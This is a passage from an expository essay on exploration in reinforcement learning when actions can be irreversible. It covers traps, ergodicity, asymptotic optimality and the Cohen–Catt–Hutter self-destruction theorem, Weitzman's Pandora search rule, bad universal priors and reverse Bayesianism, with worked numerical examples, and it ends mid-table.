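Suppose the third button on the six-button panel burns out the circuit, so that every later press earns nothing. A person who tries the buttons in order earns 3 points, then 5, and then nothing more. If they left the third button until last, they would earn 24 points before burning out the circuit. Either way, they miss nearly all of the 900 points that a hundred presses of the fourth button would have earned.

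A long horizon kept the losses from exploration small on the ordinary panel, but it makes them large here because one bad trial forfeits everything that would have come after it. Each further press the person had hoped to make adds 9 points to the loss.

### Traps and catastrophic actions

A *catastrophic action* makes good outcomes permanently unreachable. A *trap* is a state, or group of states, that the agent can enter but not leave. The two usually occur together, but a room that locks behind the agent and then gives it the highest possible reward forever is a trap that is not catastrophic to enter.

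In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "catastrophe" for errors that nothing can repair. A large loss is not catastrophic if the agent can still earn it back. Their example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car crash, which the car cannot make up for by driving well afterwards.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses "trap" more narrowly, for a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to the horizon. An action enters a trap if it lowers the best long-run average payoff that a fully informed agent could still get. By this test, the pleasant locked room is not a trap, but a button that permanently halves every payoff on the panel leads to one, even though the person can still earn 4.5 points a press. Whether that button is also catastrophic depends on which outcomes count as good.

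### Assuming that every mistake can be repaired

Much of the theory of learning by trial assumes *ergodicity*, which rules out traps. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses a version in which an environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Informally, this means the agent can eventually recover from any mistake.

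*Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) calls such an environment *communicating* and measures how forgiving it is by its *diameter*,

$$D = \max_{s,s'}\,\min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under policy } \pi\right].$$

The diameter is the largest number of steps an agent might need to get from one state to another by the quickest route. The lock with a display, described earlier, has a diameter of 9. Getting from zero to nine takes nine correct presses, and no other route between states needs more because one wrong press leads back to zero.

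A finite diameter is what makes it affordable to try everything when actions change the state. Suppose that every action has a fixed effect and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. From wherever it stands, the agent can reach some state with an untried action in at most $D$ steps, using only moves it has already tested. To see why, take the shortest route to any state that still has an untried action. If the agent has tested every move on that route, it can follow it. If it hasn't, the route passes through a nearer state with an untried action, and the agent can stop there. With $|S|$ states and $K$ actions, trying every action in every state therefore takes at most

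$$|S|\,K\,(D+1)$$

steps. For the lock this gives 600, comfortably above the 330 presses counted earlier. The agent then knows the whole environment and needs at most $D$ more steps to get to wherever the best plan requires it to be. Its total loss has a limit that doesn't depend on the horizon, just as on the simple panel. If the environment contains a trap, $D$ is infinite and the limit disappears.

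Researchers use the word "ergodic" for several conditions of different strength. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a strict one, that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever fixed policy it follows. The lock fails this condition, since somebody who always presses the same wrong button at zero stays there. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* requires only that some policy visit every state infinitely often, a weaker condition that still rules out dead ends.

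Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter can't recover by itself from a crash. Human learners seem to know without being told that some actions can't be undone. A novice flying a model helicopter lifts it just off the ground and sets it down again, and a skier avoids a slope that ends in a valley with no lift.

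Two other common methods keep traps out of the mathematics. One returns the agent to its starting state at regular intervals, as a video game does. The other excludes past mistakes from the regret calculation, so an agent in a trap incurs no further regret as long as it does its best there. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to do well by these standards in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. If one button were fatal, an exhaustive explorer would hit it by its sixth press. The ε-greedy agent described earlier, which has a one-in-sixty chance per press of hitting a given button at random, would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 300 presses, even if it never pressed the fatal button on purpose.

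### Two doors

Without some such assumption, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* proves this with a single choice, which can be pictured as two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, with no way back from either.

There are two possible worlds. In one the left door is the good one, and in the other the right door is. An agent with no prior information has seen nothing that differs between them, so it must behave the same way in both. Let $q$ be the probability that it opens the left door. Over $T$ steps, its expected regret is

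$$(1-q)\,T \quad\text{in the first world and}\quad q\,T \quad\text{in the second.}$$

The two add up to $T$, so the agent loses at least $T/2$ in at least one world. Learning theorists ask for *vanishing regret*, an average loss per step that shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. Here the worst-case average never falls below one half. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes from the same example that the general problem of learning from rewards is not learnable, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret on it.

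On the ordinary panel, an agent that skips a button may miss the best payoff forever, and it can remove that risk by pressing the button. When traps are possible, pressing the button carries an equally large risk. As Plaut and colleagues describe the dilemma, the agent can't neglect an untried action that might lead to paradise, but it also can't risk one that might lead to disaster.

Prior information can lower the expected loss. Someone with good reason to think the left door is right in nine worlds out of ten can open it and expect to lose only 0.1 per step, averaged over all ten. In the tenth world, though, the person still loses everything.

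Exhaustive exploration does especially badly in a variant by Kosoy. An agent receives a reward of 1 at each step for as long as it keeps taking action $a$. If it takes action $b$, it moves to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that picks an action at random and repeats it for as long as it is rewarded gets the maximum reward half the time. An exhaustive explorer tries both actions, so in both environments it ends up in the zero-reward state with a total reward of at most 1.

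### An illustration with fatal actions

The two doors are a worst case. When an agent has some idea of how common fatal actions are, it can work out how much exploring is worthwhile. The following example illustrates this with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose that each untried action is fatal with probability $p$, independently of the others. If it isn't fatal, it has a lasting payoff that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The time spent trying actions is negligible, so only the final payoff matters, and a dead agent gets 0. An agent that tries $n$ actions survives with probability $(1-p)^n$. The best of $n$ such payoffs is $n/(n+1)$ on average, so trying $n$ actions and keeping the best is worth

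$$(1-p)^n\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ this gives:

| Actions tried | Chance of surviving | Average best payoff | Worth of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| 9 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.822 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.822 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.952 | 0.779 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.980 | 0.593 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.990 | 0.362 |

Trying a hundred actions is worth less than trying one, because the later trials add almost nothing to the best payoff and each is as dangerous as the first.

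Going from $n-1$ trials to $n$ multiplies the worth of the plan by

$$(1-p)\,\frac{n^2}{n^2-1},$$

which is above 1 only when $pn^2 < 1$. The best number of trials is therefore about $1/\sqrt p$. At $p = 0.01$ the tenth trial leaves the worth exactly where it was, which is why 9 and 10 tie. If each action were a hundred times safer, the agent should try only ten times as many. On a panel of six such buttons, trying them all is still better than planning to try fewer, and is worth about 0.807. With six thousand buttons, the chance of surviving a complete pass is below one in $10^{26}$.

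An agent can do better by using its results so far to decide when to stop. If its best payoff so far is $x$, one more trial leaves it with the larger of $x$ and the new payoff, provided it survives. The expected payoff after that trial is $(1-p)(1+x^2)/2$, so the trial is worthwhile if this exceeds $x$. At $p = 0.01$ the two are equal when $x$ is about 0.868, so the agent should stop at the first payoff above that.

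If the supply of actions doesn't run out, this rule is also worth about 0.868. An agent holding exactly the threshold payoff does equally well by keeping it or continuing to search. If it continues, it will stop only at a higher payoff, so continuing is worth the same as starting a new search. The rule takes about seven trials on average and kills about 7% of the agents that use it, compared with nearly 9% of agents that always try nine actions.

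The assumption of independence matters greatly. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that every action is fatal and a 99% chance that none is. Any single action is as dangerous as before, but an agent that survives its first trial can safely try all the rest. Trying a hundred is then worth 0.980 instead of 0.362. The risk of each further trial is the chance that it is fatal given that the earlier ones were not.

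That chance is also hard to learn from experience. An agent that is still making choices has never taken a fatal action, so a simple count of past deaths always gives an estimate of zero, whatever $p$ is.

### Doing as well as possible from here on

Since no agent can guarantee vanishing regret in environments with traps, theorists have looked for a more modest standard. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask only that an agent eventually do as well as it still can. After a history $h_{<t}$ of actions, observations and rewards, let $V^\pi(h_{<t})$ be the payoff that the agent's policy $\pi$ can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less, and let $V^*(h_{<t})$ be the highest payoff that any policy could expect from the same point. Both are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of some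 class,

$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0,$$

and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over time goes to zero:

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^*(h_{<k}) - V^\pi(h_{<k})\right] \to 0.$$

For a slot machine with a good arm and a bad one, the strong version requires the chance of pulling the bad arm to approach zero. The weak version allows an agent to pull the bad arm deliberately at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever, because these pulls' share of all its choices still approaches zero.

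Both versions of asymptotic optimality compare the agent with the best policy *from its present position*. An agent that opens the wrong door is asymptotically optimal after that, because no policy could do better behind that door. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could enter an inescapable "hell" and still count as optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the extreme case of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives a reward of 0 from then on.

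*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the source of the original two-door example, argues for scoring this way. It proposes counting the wrong door as one wrong decision instead of $T$ lost points, on the grounds that nobody deserves much blame for a single bad choice made with too little information. This is a fair measure of whether the agent learns from experience, but not of whether it will come to harm.

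Even this standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate, if the agent discounts later rewards in a computable way. In their proof, going up pays ½ and going down pays 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop going down for long stretches, because its expected payoff at the start of each stretch would be too low. A second environment is the same except that one more long stretch of going down would unlock a reward of 1 forever. The agent never discovers this, so its expected payoff stays at least ¼ below the best possible from then on.

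An agent that explores at random can avoid this obstacle, because at any given step it is very unlikely to be about to waste time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* constructs such an agent, called Inq, which discounts the future at a constant rate. Inq is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly.

### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

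Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that asymptotic optimality is not a safe goal, even though it is a weak requirement. Their result concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate, though to any desired accuracy. It assumes that the agent's value never approaches 1 in its actual environment, which they call the *No Heaven* assumption. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't reach a point after which it gets nearly the maximum nearly all the time.

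Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything repeatedly. Suppose the agent can press a red button whenever it likes, and it presses the button three times and then never again.

1. Construct a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth press of the red button, and then pays the maximum reward forever. A program that can simulate the real environment can simulate this one too, since it only has to count presses as well.
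2. The agent never makes the fourth press, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
3. In the second environment, a single press would always raise the agent's value to 1. By the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below 1 by some fixed margin. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there.

This contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must press the button a fourth time. The same reasoning applies to every later press.

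The *Try Everything* lemma extends this from single presses to whole plans. If a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, then for any plan that a program could carry out and any number of steps $m$, the agent will, with probability 1, follow the plan for $m$ steps from that kind of situation infinitely many times. The proof builds up the plan one step at a time. If the agent completes the first nine steps of a ten-step plan infinitely often, it has infinitely many opportunities to take the tenth, and it can't ignore the possibility that the tenth step leads to heaven.

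The main theorem follows quickly. Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if there is a plan, a recognisable situation that never stops recurring, and a fixed number of steps within which the plan would bring about the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan again and again. The chance that the event still hasn't happened after $j$ separate attempts is at most

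$$(1-\varepsilon)^j,$$

which goes to zero. Even if each attempt has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the event, it will have happened after 5,000 attempts in more than 99% of cases. With probability 1, therefore, every event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible. The agent's own destruction is one such event.

The result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents covers only opportunities that come up with a positive long-run frequency. If self-destruction were possible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a strongly optimal agent would eventually destroy itself, but a weakly optimal one might not.

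Researchers already knew that agents built to achieve vanishing regret in ergodic environments fall into traps when traps exist. These agents aim to do as well as was possible from the start. The new result is more troubling because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker standard, yet the exploration it requires is still enough to ruin the agent.

Cohen and colleagues identify three agents that meet one of the two standards: Inq, an agent that uses Thompson sampling, and BayesExp, which explores in bursts whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a gradually falling threshold. All three try everything even where the No Heaven assumption fails. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, where each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points at every step from then on, these agents explored until they fell into a trap. An agent that left exploration to a mentor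 avoided the traps.

### What "incapacitated" means

Under the theorem, the agent may never be destroyed, but only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent *incapacitated*. They admit that a chess program that can't destroy itself is not incapacitated in any ordinary sense. But a person or an autopilot normally has many ways to bring about its own destruction, and could lose them all only by losing much of its power to act. As an example, they say that staff at mental hospitals know even a pen gives somebody the means to destroy themselves.

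The formal definition is broader than the word suggests. If people removed every hazard from the agent's surroundings, destruction would become inaccessible without the agent losing any useful ability. The definition also requires a fixed minimum chance $\varepsilon$, so it excludes dangers whose probability shrinks toward zero. Suppose the chance that an attempt destroys the agent falls from ¼ to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, as in the search that may never succeed. Destruction then counts as inaccessible in the long run, but the agent still has a 50% chance of eventually being destroyed.

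Cohen and colleagues do not formally define "destroyed", and they regard this as an advantage. Any simple definition has counterexamples. If "destroyed" meant that all later rewards are 0, it would cover an agent that had first arranged for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere, and some people would say that such an agent survives. The theorem holds for every event, so readers can use whatever definition they prefer. A footnote shows that a precise definition exists in principle: the agent counts as destroyed if a particular person, shown its history, would say so with a probability above 90%.

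The theorem does not limit how long the event takes to happen, so an agent might thrive for a billion steps first. The proof also applies to good events, so the same agent will stumble on every one that remains accessible, if it lasts long enough.

The theorem does not apply to the exhaustive explorer at the panel, because trying each action once is far too little exploration to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. For example, the explorer would fail in the environment where the fourth press of the red button leads to heaven. But if a fatal action is on its list, it will still take that action within $K$ choices.

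### Can a real agent rule out the strange worlds?

The proof relies on environments in which pressing a familiar button one more time suddenly brings permanent bliss, a possibility nobody takes seriously at an ordinary panel. In the forum discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the participant who objected that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow also argued that people usually have a fair idea of what to expect when they try new foods, meet new people or consider new ideas, so exploring hardly feels like rolling dice.

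The paper's author replies that people are only *pretty sure* the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. He grants that a best policy exists for the true environment and that somebody could follow it. But he argues that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, we must still choose between destroying ourselves and giving up knowledge, and possibly good policies with it. For example, a society that slowed down some areas of science because a discovery there might be ruinous would choose safety without ever learning what it had given up.

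One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be losing a great deal by not knowing.

I side with the objection about the theorem's reach and with the reply about the underlying problem.

The proof requires an agent that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent that gives no weight to the possibility that a fourth press leads to heaven has no reason to make it. But the child's question was about an ordinary world, in which he had some evidence, a small remaining doubt, and a test he could run only once. He sensibly gave up on asymptotic optimality. An ideal Bayesian learner such as AIXI may also give it up, because it can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

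It is less clear what guarantee should replace asymptotic optimality. One participant in the discussion suggests measuring an agent against the best of a limited class of simple strategies, but can't find a suitable class, because the obvious ones include a strategy that picks the best answer by luck. The author has no good general replacement either, beyond requiring an agent to do at least as well as a trusted mentor.

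### When trying everything is still reasonable

Exhaustive exploration keeps its guarantee where no action is catastrophic. Some situations are already like this, such as the ordinary panel, and others are made safe by design. For example, in a video game that restarts after every death, a fatal move loses only one life. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents making a child's surroundings nearly ergodic: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not."

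Where catastrophic actions exist, the agent needs a reliable way to rule them out before it starts. In the fatal-action example, trying all $K$ actions is the best plan of its kind only if the chance that any one of them is fatal is at most $1/K^2$. That is one in 36 for six actions, one in 10,000 for a hundred, and one in 36 million for six thousand. A screening method that is good enough for a short list can therefore be far too unreliable for a long one. Screening can also wrongly exclude a harmless action that happens to be the best.

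Moldovan and Abbeel try to build the screening into the exploration itself. Their agent may follow a policy only if, when somebody recalls it, it could get back to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. They show that simpler definitions of safety go wrong:

- A list of safe actions isn't enough, because the same action can be harmless in one plan and part of a fatal sequence in another.
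- Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough if the agent doesn't know which way it is.
- Averaging over possible worlds can hide a trap. Suppose a door always opens from the inside in half of the possible worlds and never does in the other half. The average is a door that opens half the time, which suggests that a few pushes will get the agent out.

Deciding whether any sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, though this leaves some safe areas unexplored.

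Any such method also needs knowledge that carries over from one situation to the next. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that an agent that can consult a mentor in only a vanishing share of situations can still do as badly as possible in the worst case. The proof divides the situations into many groups, and the agent can't use the right action in one group to work out the right action in another. The agent never asks about most groups, so it has to guess in those.

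Finally, the risk may be worth taking if the agent has little to lose. In the fatal-action example, an agent with a secure payoff of $x$ should accept one more trial whenever the chance of death is below

$$\frac{(1-x)^2}{1+x^2}.$$

An agent with a secure payoff of 0.9 should accept a risk of death of at most about 0.55%. That limit rises to 20% when the secure payoff is 0.5, and to about 62% when it is 0.2.

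A loss that is fatal to one agent can also be minor for a group that shares its records. If a thousand people have identical panels and one burns theirs out by pressing the third button, the group loses a thousandth of its income and the other 999 know which button to avoid. Kosoy notes that most learning methods with proven guarantees require fatal mistakes to be either impossible or acceptable during training, and that neither is true of flying a spaceship or operating on a patient when no simulation is accurate enough to practise on.

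## Stopping before everything has been tried

Even when a new button can do no lasting harm, an agent that tries it gives up a press of a familiar one. An agent with a prior can weigh that loss against what the new button is likely to add, and may leave some buttons untried. An agent that tries a random sample of the buttons also leaves some untried, but it fixes the number of trials in advance, whereas an agent with a prior can use its results to decide when to stop.

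### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a simplified version of this problem. A searcher he calls Pandora faces several closed boxes, each holding an unknown payoff $x$. The payoffs are independent, and she knows the probability distribution of each. She pays a fee $c$ to open a box. She can open boxes in any order and stop at any time, but she keeps only the best payoff she has found.

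Suppose one box is left and she already has a payoff of $z$ in hand. If she opens the box she pays $c$, and she gains $x - z$ if the box holds more than $z$ and nothing otherwise. She is indifferent when

$$c = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(x - z,\, 0)\right].$$

The $z$ that solves this equation is the box's *reservation value*, which depends only on that box. Weitzman proves that she does best by opening boxes in descending order of reservation value and stopping when her best find exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

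If payoffs are uniform on 0 to 1 and the fee is 0.02, the equation becomes

$$0.02 = \int_z^1 (x - z)\,dx = \frac{(1-z)^2}{2},$$

which gives $z = 0.8$. With six such boxes, Pandora stops at the first payoff above 0.8. She opens 3.7 boxes on average and ends with 0.770 after fees, compared with 0.737 if she always opened all six. With a hundred boxes she ends with 0.8, while opening them all would cost 2 in fees for a payoff that can't exceed 1.

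She opens all six boxes if the first five payoffs fall below 0.8, which happens about 33% of the time. With a hundred boxes, she has about a one in four billion chance of reaching the last one. If the boxes were free, each would have a reservation value of 1, no payoff could exceed it, and she would open every box. With any positive fee, she might stop early. The expected gain in the equation has to equal the fee, so each box must sometimes hold more than its reservation value, and such a payoff also exceeds the reservation value of every later box. If the fee is above 0.5, she opens none.

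### Why the riskier box can come first

In Weitzman's example, an organisation has two possible research projects that would produce the same commodity, so it will use only one of the results. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 one time in five, and otherwise nothing. Without the delays and interest rate that Weitzman includes, alpha alone is worth 62.5 and omega alone 28, yet omega has a reservation value of 140 and alpha only 70.

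If the organisation starts with alpha, it will also develop omega whatever alpha yields, because a one-in-five chance of 240 is worth the fee even if it already has 100. It therefore pays both fees and ends with 75 on average. If it starts with omega, it can skip alpha whenever omega succeeds, which saves 15 a fifth of the time and raises the average to 78. With the delays and interest included, Weitzman gets 56.3 for omega first and 55.9 for alpha first.

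The only part of a box's distribution that affects its place in the order is the chance of a payoff high enough to end the search, because Pandora can always fall back on something else if the payoff is low. Weitzman concludes that long shots with high payoffs are prime candidates to investigate early, even when they are unlikely to be the final choice.

### Why the rule is optimal

Weitzman proves the rule by induction on the number of closed boxes. A shorter, later argument replaces the fee with a deal in which Pandora opens a box for free but, if she keeps its payoff, hands over the part above the reservation value $z$. By the definition of $z$, she hands over $c$ on average, the same as the fee, if she always keeps payoffs above $z$, and less if she sometimes passes one up. The deal is therefore at least as good for her as the fee.

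Under the deal, a box is never worth more to her than the smaller of $x$ and $z$. No strategy can therefore average more than

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \min(x_i, z_i)\right].$$

Weitzman's rule reaches this limit. A payoff above its own box's reservation value also exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed, so Pandora stops and keeps it. When she stops, no other box, open or closed, has a higher capped value than the box whose payoff she keeps.

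### From boxes back to buttons

The rule can fail when the problem changes slightly. If Pandora may open only one of the two projects, she should choose alpha, even though she should open omega first when she may open both. If payoffs are correlated, opening one box changes what she expects of the others, and Weitzman doubts that any simple rule covers this case. Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025) let her partly open a box for a lower fee and prove a hardness result for that version.

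Weitzman also notes that his discount factor can represent the chance of surviving a trial. With no fee and a 1% risk of death, his formula gives 0.868, the stopping threshold in the earlier example with fatal actions. If each action instead gives a known reward once and may be fatal, the best order is by reward divided by risk of death, highest first. An action with a reward of 10 and a 10% risk comes before one with a reward of 50 and a 60% risk.

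*Pandora*'s payoffs arrive only at the end, whereas a person at the panel earns points during the search. *A more general Pandora’s rule?* (2015) points out that Weitzman's model leaves out the large class of problems in which every prize uncovered counts. The panel is simple enough to work out directly. Suppose each button pays a steady amount, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and there are always more to try. With $N$ presses left and a best payoff so far of $y$, staying put earns $Ny$. One more trial, followed by the better of the two buttons, earns on average

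$$\frac12 + (N-1)\,\frac{1+y^2}{2}.$$

The trial is worthwhile as long as $y$ is below $\sqrt N/(\sqrt N + 1)$. This threshold is 0.91 with a hundred presses left and 0.99 with ten thousand. Having more presses left therefore justifies more trials, but someone with six thousand buttons and ten thousand presses would usually stop trying new ones after about a hundred.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

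Boxes and steady buttons need only one trial each. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an action may improve later, so that no number of failures proves it worthless. A safe action always pays ½. A doubtful one pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from that step on. The agent gives probability ½ to the possibility that the doubtful action never improves and

$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

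to each possible step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, so that step 0 gets ¼. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by 0.9, and the scale is such that 1 at every step is worth 1.

An agent that never tries the doubtful action gets 0.5. If it tries it at step 0 and goes back to the safe action after a failure, it expects

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac34 \cdot 0.9 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.5875,$$

so it should explore. But suppose it tries the doubtful action at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that the action will ever improve is now 1/103. Another trial would give up ½ for one step, and even if success meant the maximum payoff from then on, the trial would be worth at most

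$$\tfrac{102}{103} \cdot 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455.$$

The agent does better by taking the safe action forever.

Cohen and colleagues' bound applies much earlier than step 100, though they don't work out the best policy. After a failure at step $t$, the chance of any later improvement is $1/(t+3)$, and a single failure at step 8 or later makes every further trial a mistake. After an earlier failure, waiting can help. If trials at steps 0 and 1 both fail, a trial at step 2 is worth 0.484, but one at step 10 is worth 0.553 because the action has had time to improve.

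If the doubtful action improves at step 101, this agent will get half the reward it could have got, and it will never find out. It was still right to stop by its own standards. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep running trials that it expected to fail.

### When the prior is bad

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly this reasoning can go wrong. Suppose the person at the panel gets 3 points from the first button and knows that no button gives more than 9. The person also assigns probability $h$ to a world in which pressing any other button ends all points for good. Leaving the first button is worth at most $9(1-h)$ points a press, which is less than 3 if $h$ is above two thirds. The first button gives 3 points in both worlds, so pressing it provides no evidence about which is real, and the person can stay there forever even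 if $h$ is only slightly above two thirds.

Leike and Hutter prove this for AIXI, the ideal learner described earlier. For any computable policy and any small number $\varepsilon$, they construct a prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as the policy's expected value, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above $\varepsilon$. The construction mixes an ordinary prior with a "hell" world, which behaves as the ordinary prior predicts until the agent departs from the policy and then gives reward 0 forever. The hell world has weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ in the mixture, so a departure is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, slightly less than $\varepsilon$. Every computable environment keeps a positive probability under this prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar theorem by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes departures.

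An agent whose prior keeps it on a policy of predicting every third bit correctly gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. Yet its forecasts of its own payoffs become accurate, because it learns about everything except the actions it avoids. An agent that cares only about the next payoff avoids this problem, because the threat of endless punishment can't deter it. So does an agent that considers only ergodic Markov decision processes and has a horizon that keeps growing, because it gives no weight to inescapable hells.

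*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats a common remedy, adding exploration such as Thompson sampling. This gets the agent to abandon the bad policy, but it also makes the agent try actions it was right to avoid. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp, an agent with added exploration, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

A neutral prior would be better, but nobody has found one. AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments with short programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to average over all languages, which failed because the required average doesn't exist. If we require each language to be easy to translate into some standard language, we still have to choose the standard.

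Some prior is therefore unavoidable. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* argues that we can't realistically promise an agent that copes with every trap, only one that is optimal given our beliefs. The commenter adds that whether a situation contains a trap depends partly on how we describe it. Suppose one action leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise, and another leads to each with probability 50%. The first action is the better gamble. If we instead treat each combination of outcomes as a separate world, the agent faces a trap in some of those worlds, but the first action is still its best choice.

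Exhaustive exploration also depends on a prior, since pressing every button makes sense only for someone who thinks a fatal button is unlikely. But some priors are better than others. The agent that stopped after step 100 had evidence from a failed trial, while the person stuck on the first button relies on a belief that none of their presses could have tested. According to the post, such groundless fears should be rare, because a world with an extra rule that makes one action fatal takes longer to describe. The commenter replies that some simple hypotheses predict well until a critical moment and then change.

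### Beliefs about what nobody has thought of

A prior covers only the possibilities the agent has thought of. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) ask how beliefs should change when the list of possibilities grows. They build the list from the actions and results the agent knows about. If two buttons can each give 0 or 9, there are four possible states of the world, one for each combination. If the agent then discovers that a button can also burn out the circuit, each button has three possible results and there are nine states.

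Karni and Vierø assume that the person maximises expected payoff before and after the discovery, and that the discovery doesn't change how the person ranks gambles over familiar results or bets that differ only in the old states. These assumptions imply that the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same. If the person gave the four old states 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and now gives the five new ones 20% in total, the old ones become 32%, 24%, 16% and 8%. This is called "reverse" Bayesianism because the person adds possibilities and scales down the old probabilities, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning removes possibilities and scales up the rest.

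Discovering a new action works differently, by splitting the existing states. Suppose the person thinks of pressing both buttons together, which might pay 0 or 9. Each old state splits in two, one for each payoff, and the probabilities of the two parts add up to the old probability, so the person's beliefs about the single buttons don't change. But the theory doesn't determine how to divide that probability, so the person has no guidance on what the new action is likely to do. Karni and Vierø reply that this is no worse than ordinary Bayesianism, which doesn't supply a prior either. That is a fair answer to a Bayesian critic, but it leaves the person with no reservation value for the new action.

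Karni and Vierø also cover cases where an agent discovers that a known action can lead to a known result, which it had thought impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. Ordinary Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of zero, but reverse Bayesianism allows it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to cases where a new result shows that old beliefs were wrong by ruling out some of the old states.

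An agent deciding whether to keep searching needs beliefs about discoveries it hasn't made yet. Karni and Vierø (2014) model someone who expects to learn of results they can't yet imagine, and who assigns both a probability and a value to that prospect. The calculation is easy with these numbers, but the numbers themselves are hard to defend. For example, if a search uses one press that would have earned 9 points, and has a 1% chance of revealing an action that earns 50 points per press, it is worthwhile when at least 22 presses remain afterwards.

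### When one probability is too precise

An agent that can't defend any single figure might use a set of probability distributions instead. *Pandora’s Box Reopened* (2025) adapts Weitzman's problem to a searcher who has no clear probabilities for what the boxes contain. The forum post *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness* argues that no way of choosing with such sets can satisfy three plausible principles:

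- *Consequentialism*: the choice depends only on the set of possible links between actions and outcomes.
- *Symmetry*: if two actions swap consequences, the agent swaps the probabilities with which it takes them.
- *Reflective stability*: an agent that can either decide for itself or hand the decision to an agent that behaves differently decides for itself.

An agent has two buttons, A and B, and faces two possibilities to which it can't assign probabilities. In the first, A causes some event and B prevents it. In the second, the effects are reversed. Swapping the buttons' effects leaves the pair of possibilities unchanged, so by symmetry the agent must press each button with probability ½.

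Now the agent may let somebody else press instead, someone who picks A 75% of the time. In a second problem, a coin toss comes after the agent has chosen who will press. On heads the chosen party faces the two buttons. On tails the event happens if the first possibility is true and doesn't happen if the second is, whatever anyone presses. This time the other party always presses B. The chances of the event are:

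| Problem | Who presses | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin | The agent | 50% | 50% |
| No coin | The other party | 75% | 25% |
| Coin | The agent | 75% | 25% |
| Coin | The other party | 50% | 50% |

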